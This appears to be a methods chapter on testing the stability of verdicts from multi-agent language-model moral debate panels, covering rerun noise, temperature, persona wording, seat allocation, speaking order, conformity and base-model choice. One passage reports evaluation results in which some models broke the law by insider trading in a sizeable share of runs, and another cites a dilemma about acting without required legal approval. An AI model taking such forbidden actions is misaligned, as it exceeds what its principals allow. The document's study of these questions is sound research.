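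When some runs disagree, the aim is to estimate how often they do. If 24 of 30 runs give the reference verdict, a 95% interval for the true share is about 63% to 90%. Comparing two setups can take many more runs. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the flip rate, a researcher needs about 32 runs of each setup if the rise is from 10% to 40%, and about 200 if it is from 10% to 20%.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, recommend this kind of power calculation after collecting 60,000 runs of AI agents fixing software bugs. They ran each configuration ten times on the same 500 tasks, and its best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Published improvements of two or three points could therefore be noise. Like debaters, the agents worked in long chains of steps in which early differences grew, though their tasks did not involve ethics.

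Thirty runs per setup is a reasonable minimum for a single case that matters. For both ADEPT panels, that would mean 60 debates and, with three turns for each of six personas, 1,080 calls to the model. A study of many dilemmas can use fewer runs for each, because it can estimate the average noise floor precisely even when its estimate for any one dilemma is imprecise. A single run, as in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, cannot show which individual verdicts would stay the same in a rerun.

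### The noise floor of moral judgments

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva provide the most detailed evidence on moral verdicts, although their four models judged alone and did not debate. They ran each of their 2,939 unedited Reddit dilemmas three times per model at temperature 0.4. Their noise floor is how often the three verdicts were not identical, which they compared with the flip rates for trivial "surface" edits and retellings from another point of view.

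The last two columns of the table cover changes to the prompt format, tested on 100 of the unedited dilemmas. The final column is for moving the instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before the user's message.

| Model | Noise floor (2,939 dilemmas) | Surface edits (2,939) | Point of view (2,939) | Explanation first (100) | System prompt (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
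| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% |

The two altered formats also disagreed with each other in 28.0% of verdicts on those 100 dilemmas, so disagreement between structured formats ranged from 22% to 28%.

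Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that surface edits stay within the noise and that changes of viewpoint clearly exceed it. The conclusion about viewpoint is safe, but the one about surface edits is less certain because the noise floor and the flip rate are calculated differently. The noise floor is the rate of any disagreement among three runs, while a flip is a new verdict that differs from the majority of those three. If a model returns its less common verdict on a dilemma 10% of the time, three runs will disagree in 27% of attempts, but one more run will differ from the majority in only 12%. With two competing verdicts, the published floor is between 1.5 and 3 times too high for this comparison. A comparable floor would be roughly 3% to 6%, so surface edits probably have a small effect. For GPT-4.1, their flip rate exceeds even the published floor.

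The comparison with prompt formats has a different problem because its 100 dilemmas are split equally among four verdicts, whereas more than half the verdicts in the full set blame the other party, which is the most stable verdict. The noise floor for those 100 dilemmas is therefore probably above 8.3%. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, especially for GPT-4.1, which had the lowest noise floor of the four models but still changed 39% of its verdicts when the instructions were moved.

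The instability was concentrated in ambiguous cases. Across the content edits to the 2,939 dilemmas, verdicts that blamed nobody flipped 54.0% of the time and verdicts that blamed everybody flipped 50.6%, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed only the other party. In one ambiguous story, the narrator questioned a girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the closing question became "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models switched to blaming the narrator.

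Normalized entropy (NE) predicted this fragility. Each model judged each of 200 randomly sampled dilemmas 15 times. Mean NE was 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude, 0.093 for Qwen and 0.157 for DeepSeek. One different verdict in 15 gives an NE of about 0.15, the smallest possible above zero, so GPT-4.1 must have given the same verdict all 15 times on at least 70% of the dilemmas.

The researchers calculated NE from runs 2 to 15 and counted flips against run 1, so that no run was used on both sides of the comparison. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek, though the paper's abstract gives a higher range of 0.37 to 0.71. The predicted flip rate rose from 15–25% for dilemmas with an NE near 0.05 to 35–55% at an NE of 0.4. An average noise floor can therefore be far too low for a hard case, so a panel debating one needs to repeat that case, whether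 or not instability on a hard question counts as a fault.

### Subtracting the noise

Researchers can also subtract a noise floor from the variation that a change produces. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) do this when measuring verdict stability in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. They gave nine models three dilemmas about whether to act, such as by stopping a chemical leak without the legal approval that the model's instructions required. Each dilemma had five paraphrases at each of five levels of severity, and each model faced every ambiguous combination 100 times at temperature 0.7.

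Suppose, as an invented example, that a model acts in 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 of its 100 runs under the five paraphrases. The variance between these rates is 0.00625. Even if the paraphrases made no difference, 100 random draws at a rate of one half would produce a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 / 100 = 0.0025. Subtracting this leaves 0.00375, which reduces the typical spread from 8 percentage points to about 6. Libert and colleagues divide the remainder by 0.30, the largest variance that five paraphrases could have, then take the square root and subtract it from 1. This gives a stability score of 0.89, where 1 means that wording has no effect.

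In their data, wording often mattered far more than random variation. At one severity level, paraphrases of the same dilemma moved Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate by 99 points, and eight of the nine models had a spread above 50 points in at least one case. For some dilemmas, though, noise was the main problem. When a financial-services agent had to decide whether to disclose a detail of its data policy, six of the nine models gave opposite verdicts to the same prompt roughly half the time. Each model acted alone in these tests.

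### Temperature as noise and as a choice

Temperature is an implementation choice that should only add noise, and there is some evidence that changing it preserves comparisons between setups. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compared two ways of organising groups of models that generate ideas. Changing the temperature shifted both groups in parallel, and the gap between them stayed between 17.7% and 26.1%.

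Temperature can also change which verdict wins, though, and researchers then have to vary it like any other analysis choice. Libert and colleagues tested this on an older scenario in which a model can break the law by trading on inside information. They ran seven models 300 times at each of 11 temperatures from 0 to 1. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the law in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and in 53.3% at 0.6. Qwen3 235B went from 1.7% to about 30%. Mistral Small stayed between 59% and 76%, and Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never broke the law. Bjarnason and colleagues saw a similar contrast on coding tasks, where one model solved 20.4% at temperature 0 and 31.4% at 1.0, while another solved about 64% at both 0 and 0.2. It is hard to know beforehand whether temperature will affect the verdicts of the model playing the personas.

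Debates still need to be repeated when the temperature is set to 0. In the insider-trading test, the violation rate varied by 3 to 10 points between repeated batches of 300 runs, and lowering the temperature did not reduce this variation. The coding agents' scores also varied at least as much at 0 as at higher settings. Temperature 0 can also hide a close call, since the persona with a 60% leaning towards Option 2 will seem certain of it. Very high temperatures can make the text unusable, as some models in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* produced fragmented text at 2.0.

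A sensible plan is to measure the noise floor at the temperature the debate will use, then repeat the measurement at two or three others, such as 0 and 1. If the same verdict leads at every temperature and only the spread changes, temperature is acting as noise. If the leading verdict changes, the results for each temperature should stay separate, like those for different base models.

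## Varying persona wording and seat allocation

Once researchers know how often the verdict changes when they rerun a panel unchanged, they can vary its personas. They can reword the description of a persona's moral view, which is an implementation choice, or assign that persona's seat to a different view, which is a substantive one.

### Writing several versions of one persona

The easiest way to get comparable versions of a persona is to change one feature of a reference text at a time. The table shows this for a consequentialist persona, using invented texts.

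| Version | Text | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | You judge a policy only by its results. Everyone's well-being counts equally, and no rule or right outweighs a better total outcome. | Nothing |
| Paraphrase | Results alone make a policy right or wrong for you. You give each person's well-being the same weight, and you would override any rule or right for a better total. | Words |
| List | The reference text as three bullet points | Layout |
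| Longer | The reference text, plus: "Results include distant and indirect effects as well as immediate ones." | Length |
| Named theory | You are an act utilitarian. | A label replaces the commitments |

The paraphrase and the list still state every commitment, so they change only the format. The longer version is riskier because an extra sentence can add emphasis. The named version is the riskiest because the model has to supply the commitments from its training, and two models may supply different ones. ADEPT's persona files contain both the name of a theory and its commitments, so a researcher could delete either and see whether the votes change. Any version that fails the earlier equivalence check describes a different view.

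Researchers can also vary how they assign the model its role. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) distinguishes a direct instruction ("You are a Hispanic woman"), a third-person one ("Think of a Hispanic woman") and an interview in which the model continues the answers of someone who has already described herself. The third-person instruction is to speak about the persona, so in a debate the model might explain consequentialism instead of defending it.

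Changing a prompt's content tests something different from changing its wording. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) gave language models 27 trolley problems, which ask whether to sacrifice some people to save others, under ten ethical framings. These included egoism, altruism and family loyalty, and a default without any moral framing served as the control. The study used these framings to see how the answers change, so they do not belong in a test of wording.

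A rewrite meant to change only a persona's format can easily change its content by accident. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, distinguishes a persona, which gives an agent a point of view, from a stance, which assigns it a position in advance. ADEPT's deontologist must never trade one person's rights for another's gain, which is already close to a stance on reallocating ventilators. Adding "for example, by moving a ventilator" to that rule would tell the agent how to vote.

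*When Order Matters* (2026), a study of debates in which agents speak in turn, includes a well-designed check of persona wording. The main experiments used prompts that set the level of five personality traits and gave instructions for each. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a short prompt that only told the agent to assume a trait, keeping the question, answer format and debate procedure the same. They reported this check for only one speaking order and one pair of models.

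Testing four alternative versions of each of six personas, one persona at a time, takes 25 setups including the reference, or 750 debates at 30 runs each. Switching all six personas together, one version at a time, takes only five setups and 150 debates. It makes sense to start with the joint switch and test personas individually if the verdict changes, although opposite effects from two personas could cancel out and go unnoticed. Ye and colleagues would ask for more checks when a simulation is meant to guide policy than when it only illustrates a possibility.

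### How much layout can matter

The most detailed evidence on layout comes from Ye and colleagues, who had two copies of a model play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Both copies had the same competitive persona, written as a prose paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with the prose version and 23.0% of the time with the list. The difference of 75.2 percentage points (95% interval 62.0 to 88.3) comes from 30 paired runs, in which both versions used the same seeds.

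The list is slightly blunter than the prose about being competitive, but its wording alone cannot explain the fall in cooperation. The table contains the same four phrases, word for word, and GPT-5.2 cooperated about 97% of the time with it. However, the table also adds row labels such as "Goal" and "Style", and "Style" may have softened the instruction to be competitive.

Each model also played against four simple programs, including one that always cooperated and one that always defected. The table shows the absolute change in the cooperation rate, in percentage points, for each change of layout.

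| Model | Prose to list, against programs | Prose to list, against each other | Prose to table, against programs | Prose to table, against each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

Across the three models other than GPT-5.2, the largest effect between two agents ranged from 7.7 points for DeepSeek to 77.7 for Claude. When the persona went from prose to a list, interaction amplified the effect in three model families and weakened it in DeepSeek. When it went from prose to a table, interaction instead weakened the effect in GPT-5.2 and Claude. GPT-5.2 reacted strongly to the table when it played against programs but hardly at all when it played against itself. Polling each persona alone takes less compute than running debates,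 but these results suggest it is a poor way to find out which wordings matter.

The program recorded a defection if it could not read an agent's answer after one retry. This could have inflated the differences, because a layout that produced more unreadable answers would look less cooperative. A debate program should record unreadable ballots as spoiled and report how many there were for each persona version.

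The size of these effects probably does not carry over to moral debates. The game has two moves and explicit payoffs, and a defection in an early round can provoke retaliation in all the later ones. Both players also had the same reworded persona. A debate panel mixes different personas and votes once, and its majority can stay the same when one vote changes. In debates too, however, two texts a person would call equivalent can produce very different behaviour, and one model's tolerance for rewording is a poor guide to another's.

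Moral language does not necessarily have a larger effect than layout. When Ye and colleagues renamed the two moves "cooperate fairly" and "exploit", cooperation between GPT-5.2 agents rose by 19.3 points. In every model family, the effect of renaming was smaller than the largest effect of layout.

In their second simulation, of a social network, GPT-5.2 agents with prose personas chose the same type of action as agents with bulleted ones 99.7% of the time, but the share of their replies and reposts aimed at people with a different opinion was about 5 percentage points higher. Rewording a debater's persona might similarly leave its vote unchanged but change which opponents it answers, which is a reason to compare more than the votes.

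### Labels and descriptions in a policy game

In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) simulated an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen, who each chose an action in 53 environmental scenarios without hearing from one another. In the 12 scenarios where the payoffs favor polluting, agents with a persona description almost never reached the polluting outcome, even when they could see the payoffs. The researchers then removed the descriptions, leaving only the role names and an instruction to act strategically. With the payoffs visible, the larger Qwen model reached the polluting outcome in 90% of runs and the smaller one in 65%, while Llama and Mistral never did.

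This suggests that a label and a description may not be interchangeable, though the instruction to act strategically may explain part of the change.

Manoranjan and Gaikwad also wrote seven versions of the personas for each scenario, which produced 2.2 to 2.4 different outcomes per scenario on average and as many as five. They attribute this variation to wording, not chance. However, the statistical test they cite measures whether some models vary more than others, so it does not show that rewording produces more outcomes than rerunning would. Some versions also told agents to put payoffs first, which changes the personas' content.

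### Personas in moral debates

*Synthetic Socratic Debates* provides broader evidence on moral questions. The researchers drew 500 personas at random from 10,800 possible combinations of age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. Four models played these personas and judged 131 relationship conflicts from Reddit on which human judges had split evenly. They rated each conflict from 1 (the narrator is to blame) to 5 (the others are).

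Ideology and personality mattered most. Libertarian-left personas blamed the narrator least and authoritarian-right personas blamed the narrator most, while social class made no significant difference. But in GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 4 Maverick, every group of personas averaged below the neutral score of 3. The persona changed how much blame the narrator received, but who was at fault depended largely on the model. Qwen3 more often blamed the other people involved.

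Each conflict had ten debates, which ended early if the two personas reached similar ratings. Libertarian personas agreed more often and in fewer turns than authoritarian ones. Personas low in openness or agreeableness agreed less often, but when they did, they were more likely to have kept their original position. A panel's membership can therefore affect both whether it reaches a verdict and which verdict it reaches.

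The prompts described the six features in different amounts of detail. They gave age as a number and ideology as a short label, but each personality trait got a paragraph, and the one for low agreeableness called the persona a person of "distrust, immorality, selfishness". Such blunt wording may account for part of the effect of personality. Description length can't be the whole explanation, because the short ideology labels also had strong effects.

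In the same study, GPT-4o averaged 2.72 as an outside observer, 3.30 when told to imagine being the narrator and 1.82 when told to imagine being the other party. It shifted blame away from whichever side it was playing. Giving a seat to an affected patient can therefore change the verdict, even if the persona is worded neutrally.

### Ways to change the seats

There are four main ways to vary who sits on a panel.

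- **Replace one view.** A researcher could swap the care ethicist for the legal arbiter and keep the other five personas. The number of votes stays the same, but the result cannot show whether the newcomer's arrival or the care ethicist's departure made the difference.
- **Leave one view out in turn.** This shows which views the verdict depends on. It also shrinks a panel of six to five, so that three votes make a majority instead of four. Filling the empty seat with a speaker who has no persona keeps the count, but such a speaker is not neutral. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, GPT-4o blamed the narrator less without a persona than with any group of personas, while LLaMA and Qwen3 blamed the narrator more.
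- **Change the number of seats per view.** A second consequentialist adds a vote and also another voice in the debate. Counting the first one's vote twice, without a new run, shows the effect of the vote alone.
- **Draw panels at random from a stated pool.** ADEPT's eight personas make 28 possible panels of six, few enough to run them all. With a larger pool, the researcher has to draw a sample and should publish the whole pool, as *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) does with the 50 personas from which it selects every team. A pool with five duty-based views and one outcome-based view will mostly produce duty-heavy panels, however random the draw.

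A model may not act out its assigned persona, so adding a persona to a panel may not add a new view. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), panels of six agents drafted a constitution, and some panels included an adversarial member called the Hegemon. A Mistral model in that role voted against no provisions in its four sessions, while a Z-AI model voted against 94%. A researcher who assumed that the Mistral panel included an opponent could conclude that opposition makes no difference. Comparing each persona's votes with its instructions before looking at the verdict would catch this.

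### Why one run per panel is not enough

Zohny replaced two of ADEPT's six personas, and three of the four who stayed changed their votes. How surprising that is depends on how often their votes would change between runs of the same panel. If each were equally likely to choose either of two options, at least three of the four would vote differently in 31% of pairs of runs. If each voted for its favourite 95% of the time, the figure would be about 0.3%. Both calculations assume independent votes, but the personas share a transcript, so three simultaneous switches are probably more likely than calculated.

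ADEPT ran each panel once, so nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Because both seats changed together, comparing the two debates cannot separate the deontologist's influence from the legal arbiter's.

A better design would vary the two seats independently. The Catholic bioethicist or the deontologist takes one, and the care ethicist or the legal arbiter takes the other. That makes four panels and, at 30 runs per panel, 120 debates. The table gives invented counts of the runs in which the nurse votes for Option 1, the rule that allows doctors to move ventilators.

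| | With the care ethicist | With the legal arbiter |
|---|---|---|
| **With the Catholic bioethicist** | 24 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| **With the deontologist** | 22 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

The nurse chooses Option 1 in 46 of 60 runs with the care ethicist and 16 of 60 with the legal arbiter, a difference of 50 percentage points. Replacing the Catholic bioethicist with the deontologist lowers the count only from 33 to 29.

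A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce such differences. The researcher shuffles the panel labels among the runs, recalculates the difference, and repeats this thousands of times. If only 1 shuffle in 1,000 gives a difference as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. The labels have to be shuffled by whole run, because the six votes in one debate are not independent. *Can AI agents make law?* shuffled whole sessions and found no detectable difference in themes between constitutions written with the Hegemon and those written without it.

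Under the same test, ADEPT's comparison is inconclusive. With one run per panel, there are only two ways to assign the labels, so even the largest difference in the predicted direction would appear in half of the arrangements. With three runs per panel, it could appear in as few as 1 in 20.

The 30 runs also provide a separate estimate of run-to-run noise for each panel, which is necessary because some panels may vary less than others. Shimao and colleagues found that a committee's roles and mix of models both affect how far repeated debates diverge, but that no simple rule predicts the direction of the effect.

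### Reporting seat effects as conditions

Suppose, in another invented example, the better design shows that panels with a legal arbiter reject reallocation in 90% of runs and panels without one do so in 50%. The report should give both figures and state that the panels differ in the legal arbiter's seat.

As with base models, a pooled average would depend on which panels the researcher included. The legal arbiter sits on 21 of the 28 panels that ADEPT's eight personas can form, so the average would be 80%. If the researcher added four personas who influenced nobody, the arbiter would sit on only half of the possible panels and the average would fall to 70%, even though no panel's behaviour had changed.

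Ye and colleagues sort audited claims into four groups: robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive and inconclusive. A verdict that depends on who sits on the panel is scope-limited, and one that depends on a persona's layout is implementation-sensitive.

Stating the condition also helps a hospital board see what to check. If the panel reliably rejects reallocation only when the legal arbiter is present, the verdict may rest on the arbiter's claim about English law. Zohny warns that personas can misstate the law, so the board should ask its own lawyers whether the claim is true.

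## Varying speaking order, turn structure and the base model

The same six personas might reach different verdicts depending on who speaks when and on which language model writes the speeches. If the legal arbiter speaks first, its claim about English law can influence the other five throughout the debate, but if it speaks last, they have already taken positions by the time they hear it.

### Simultaneous and sequential turns

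In a sequential debate, the personas speak one after another, and each prompt contains everything said so far. In a simultaneous debate, they all write their speeches for a round at once, then see each other's speeches before the next round. ADEPT uses sequential speeches followed by a secret ballot.

The first round of a simultaneous debate records each persona's position before it has read the others' speeches. In a sequential debate, only the first speaker's opening is independent of the other speeches. Simultaneous turns don't remove order completely, because the program still has to paste the speeches into the next prompt in some order. *When Order Matters* cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which viewpoints placed later in the prompt had more influence on the outcome.

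### Testing order without running every permutation

Six speakers can take the floor in 720 different orders. At 30 runs each, that is 21,600 debates. A balanced Latin square needs only six orders. With the personas labelled A to F, one such square is:

| Order | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | F | C | E | D |
| 2 | B | C | A | D | F | E |
| 3 | C | D | B | E | A | F |
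| 4 | D | E | C | F | B | A |
| 5 | E | F | D | A | C | B |
| 6 | F | A | E | B | D | C |

Each row shifts every letter in the row above forward by one, with F becoming A. Every persona speaks once in each position and directly after each of the others exactly once. Orders 4 to 6 are orders 1 to 3 reversed, so every persona speaks before each of the others in exactly three of the six orders. A panel of five needs ten orders for the same balance.

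Thirty runs of each of the six speaking orders take 180 debates. Five runs of each take 30, which is enough to average the verdict over the orders but would reveal only a large difference between them. Shuffling the order at random for every run is simpler and averages the verdict in the same way. The researcher should then log the order used in each run, because otherwise its effect can't be separated from the noise floor.

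*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tests all six speaking orders of a neutral agent, a Republican and a Democrat. Order had a significant effect on the agents' average attitudes in debates on abortion, climate change and gun violence. All three agents leaned further right early on when the Republican opened, and further left when the Democrat did. The difference had mostly disappeared by the closing remarks.

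That suggests the effect of speaking order can disappear if a debate runs long enough. But many debate programs stop as soon as everyone agrees, which may happen in the first round, while the effect is still strong. The stopping rule is therefore another setup choice to vary.

### A thousand dilemmas under two protocols

The most detailed evidence on moral questions comes from Sachdeva and van Nuenen's *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*. From a pool of 3,272 Reddit dilemmas posted in early 2025, they took the 1,000 on which human commenters disagreed most and had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash decide who was to blame. The models, which had no personas, chose among the forum's five verdicts and argued for up to four rounds, stopping once they agreed. The main experiments included about 15,000 debates, and another 15,000 used DeepSeek and Llama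 models.

In simultaneous debates between two models, the results were:

| Pairing | Agreed in round one | Never agreed | Revised their first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6% | 17.4% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

GPT-4.1 revised its verdict in 0.6–3.1% of dilemmas, compared with 28–41% for Claude and Gemini. These shares include debates that ended in round one because the models already agreed, so the gap is wider among debates that began with a disagreement. Since GPT-4.1 rarely revised its verdicts, the final verdicts in its debates largely resembled its initial ones. In the first round, it blamed only the other party in 79–85% of dilemmas, compared with 51–56% for the other two.

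Sequential turns reversed this pattern. When Claude spoke first, nearly 90% of its debates with GPT-4.1 ended in round one, because GPT-4.1 adopted Claude's verdict. When GPT-4.1 spoke first, only about 40% did. The two models agreed 66.1% of the time when neither saw the other's answer, so Claude disagreed more often after reading GPT-4.1's verdict than when judging independently. The sequential prompt told each model its place in the order, which may have contributed. Gemini also adopted the first speaker's verdict when it spoke second, and about 90% of those debates ended in round one.

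With three models speaking in turn, nearly every debate reached consensus, but the verdict depended on speaking order. When GPT-4.1 spoke first and Claude last, more than 70% of dilemmas ended with only the other party blamed. Moving Claude to second place removed this effect. GPT-4.1 also revised its verdict more often when it spoke directly after Claude. A test that only moves one speaker from first to last would miss effects like these, which is a good reason to balance who follows whom.

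### Inertia and conformity

Sachdeva and van Nuenen summarised these patterns with a multinomial model, a statistical model that estimates the probability of each possible verdict. Every verdict gets a score made up of five parts:

- how much this language model favours the verdict in general;
- how much this dilemma invites it;
- a bonus if the model gave the same verdict in the previous round (inertia);
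- a bonus for each time the verdict came up in earlier rounds (conformity to previous rounds);
- a bonus for each model that has already given it in the current round (within-round conformity).

A verdict is more probable the higher its score is compared with the others. The table gives the three bonuses as odds ratios, the factors by which they multiply the odds of a verdict. A value of 1 means no effect.

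| Model | Inertia | Conformity to previous rounds | Within-round conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.31 | 1.30 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.39 | 1.47 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.76 | 0.99 | 5.21 |

Suppose each model has a 20% chance of blaming the narrator. If one earlier speaker in the round blamed the narrator, that chance would rise to about 70% for GPT-4.1 and 57% for Gemini, but stay just above 20% for Claude.

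The conformity model uses only verdicts, so it cannot distinguish copying from persuasion. Each speaker also reads the earlier speakers' explanations, and GPT-4.1 may have found Claude's reasons convincing. But in the simultaneous debates, GPT-4.1 read the same kind of explanations between rounds, after giving its first verdict, and hardly ever changed its mind. Whether it had already given a verdict seems to have mattered more than the other side's arguments.

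DeepSeek-V3.2 had about as much inertia as GPT-4.1, but its within-round odds ratio was about 0.5, so it was less likely to give a verdict it had just read. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, changed its verdict in 45% of dilemmas, more than any other model, and still failed to reach consensus in 28–31%.

The default prompt told the models that finding the correct verdict was the top priority. When the prompt gave consensus equal weight, all three models revised their verdicts more often, though GPT-4.1 remained the least flexible. According to the paper's published rates, consensus became more common in two of the three pairings, although its text states that consensus did not increase. For example, the share of debates between GPT-4.1 and Gemini that never reached agreement fell from 17.4% to 7.3%.

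First-round verdicts may differ from the verdicts a model would give alone. Gemini blamed only the other party in about 27% of dilemmas when it judged by itself under a shorter prompt, and in 51–52% when the prompt described a debate that had not yet started. The other two models shifted much less. A pre-debate vote is therefore a fair baseline only if it comes from the same prompt as the debate.

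Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment once to limit costs, though they think 1,000 dilemmas make the averages robust. They also note that newer models, which reason before they answer, have replaced the ones they tested. The reported odds ratios are probably out of date, and a researcher using a newer model should measure the effect of order again.

### How much speaking first helps

*When Order Matters* isolates the first speaker's advantage by keeping the participants the same and reversing their order. Each team had one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one, in ten combinations drawn from seven models. The teams answered 798 multiple-choice questions, mostly on science and mathematics, and the majority answer after four rounds became the team's answer.

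The researchers measured influence on questions where the strong and weak models gave different answers alone and the team chose one of those answers. The team chose the strong model's answer 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. Accuracy fell from 68.8% to 66.4%. The strong model lost less influence when it was much better than the weak one.

Telling the strong model to be less agreeable recovered 9.6 of the 21 points it had lost by speaking last. In a moral panel, a persona instructed never to compromise, as ADEPT's personas partly are by their forbidden moves, may similarly lose less by speaking late than a conciliatory one.

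These questions had correct answers, so a late speaker with a good argument had a fair chance of persuading the others. Moral questions have no correct answer to check against, which could make the first speaker's advantage larger. The advantage could also be smaller if personas hold their assigned principles more firmly than models hold an answer about algebra. *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026) provides some evidence from debates without a correct answer, in which the agent that spoke first won more often than chance, whichever side it argued and whichever model it used.

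### Group structure on moral questions

In *MAEBE*, Erisken, Gothard and colleagues (2025) asked groups of six agents to rate their agreement, from 1 to 7, with 90 moral statements, each about either causing harm for a greater good or making personal sacrifices for strangers. Some groups consisted of six copies of one model, and others had one agent from each of six models. The agents either spoke in turn for four rounds, in an order reshuffled for every run, or communicated only through a supervisor that summarised the others' answers.

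The isolated models received the same prompt as the groups, which told them that they were part of a group. Their answers closely matched those of the first speakers in the groups, so any later difference came from the interaction.

Most differences were small. Six of the 12 comparisons between a model alone and six copies of it were clearly significant, and a seventh was borderline. The test probably overstates the evidence, because it treated each agent's final rating as independent although the six agents had read the same discussion. The mixed groups moved further. On the harm statements, their ratings differed substantially from the average of their members' individual ratings. That difference vanished when Erisken and colleagues reversed both the statements and the rating scale, which should not have affected the result.

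A separate language model then labelled the agents' stated reasons for their answers, attributing 62.8% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's relevant answers to peer pressure, 42.7% of Llama's, 24.8% of GPT-4o-mini's and 0.2% of Gemini's. This is almost the opposite of the pattern in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's sequential debates, where Gemini yielded to earlier speakers and Claude did not. The two studies used different versions of both models and measured different things, and the reasons a model gives needn't match whether it changed its answer. Still, a model's independence in one study is a poor guide to how it will behave on another panel.

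When the supervisor was prompted to talk agents out of their first answers, the share of reasons labelled as peer pressure rose from 28.5% to 43.9%.

Erisken and colleagues report that other changes, including hiding the first round's answers and giving the agents personas, had little effect on the scores. However, these scores are averages over many questions, so shifts in opposite directions can cancel out, and the same changes could still affect a panel's verdict on a single case.

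### Changing the base model

Changing the base model is the hardest test of a verdict because models differ in their moral leanings, in how they interpret each persona and in how readily they yield to earlier speakers. These all change at once, so if the verdict changes too, it is hard to tell which of them caused it.

*Preserving Disagreement* (Sela, 2026) compared panels played by one small model with panels played by seven. Three advocates debated policy options, then seven evaluators with assigned values, such as security or efficiency, read the debate and independently ranked the options. In the housing debate, expanding public housing won 23 of 25 runs when Mistral 7B played every part. When each evaluator used a different model, it won only 12 of 35, while rent control won 15. In the child welfare debate, one option won all 25 single-model runs and 32 of 35 mixed runs. It offered families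 more resources than its rivals, so it was an easier choice.

Sela always paired the same model with the same role, so the housing result could come from the models or from how well each suited its role. Rotating the models among the roles separates the two. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, did this in a simulated social network, where every persona appeared under different models. In runs with four models, the base model explained 31.7% of the variation in how many comments an agent's posts received, and the persona explained 5.6%. Comments are a different outcome from votes, but the design is easy to apply to a debate. With six personas and three models, each model plays two personas per run, and three rotations are enough for every model to play every persona.

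The vote probably depends on the persona if the nurse votes for Option 1 whichever model plays it, and on the model if a particular model votes for Option 1 whichever seat it takes.

The persona sometimes matters more than the base model. In *Consistent but Biased* (2026), a study of simulated clinical decisions, an autocratic chair raised the share of decisions to operate immediately by 37 percentage points and an avoidant one lowered it by 57. With a different model, the effects were still 30 and 50 points, while switching models changed the rates by only 3 to 20. The comparison covered ten cases, each run once with the new model, so one case accounts for 10 points.

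The verdict can also stay the same while the debate behind it changes. Ersoz (2026), in *12 Angry AI Agents*, had two models play the twelve jurors of the film *12 Angry Men*. Seventeen of the 18 juries failed to reach a unanimous verdict, so the models look almost identical by outcome alone. But GPT-4o's jurors changed their votes about once per run, whatever their instructions. Llama-4-Scout's did so twice on average, and six times when the prompt told them to keep an open mind. Ersoz attributes this difference to the intensity of the models' training on human feedback, but the models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't establish the cause. Recording vote changes as well as verdicts would reveal such differences in the debates.

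### Why agreement within one model is weak evidence

A 6–0 vote looks like six opinions, but if one model played every persona, its leanings may lie behind all six votes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a similar problem among language models that judge which of two answers is better. If n judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as this many independent judges:

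n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The main panel had ten judges, made from five small models with two prompt styles each. The correlation between judges was 0.206, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Judges with the same prompt style shared no more errors than judges with different styles, which suggests that rewording the instructions does little to make judges independent.

If o3's leanings gave the votes of ADEPT's six personas a correlation of 0.5, for example, the six votes would be worth about 1.7 independent ones. The real correlation is unknown, and it may be lower because the personas are instructed to disagree. A moral panel doesn't have the known answers against which Hossain and colleagues could measure errors, so a researcher could instead measure how strongly the personas' pre-debate votes correlate across many dilemmas.

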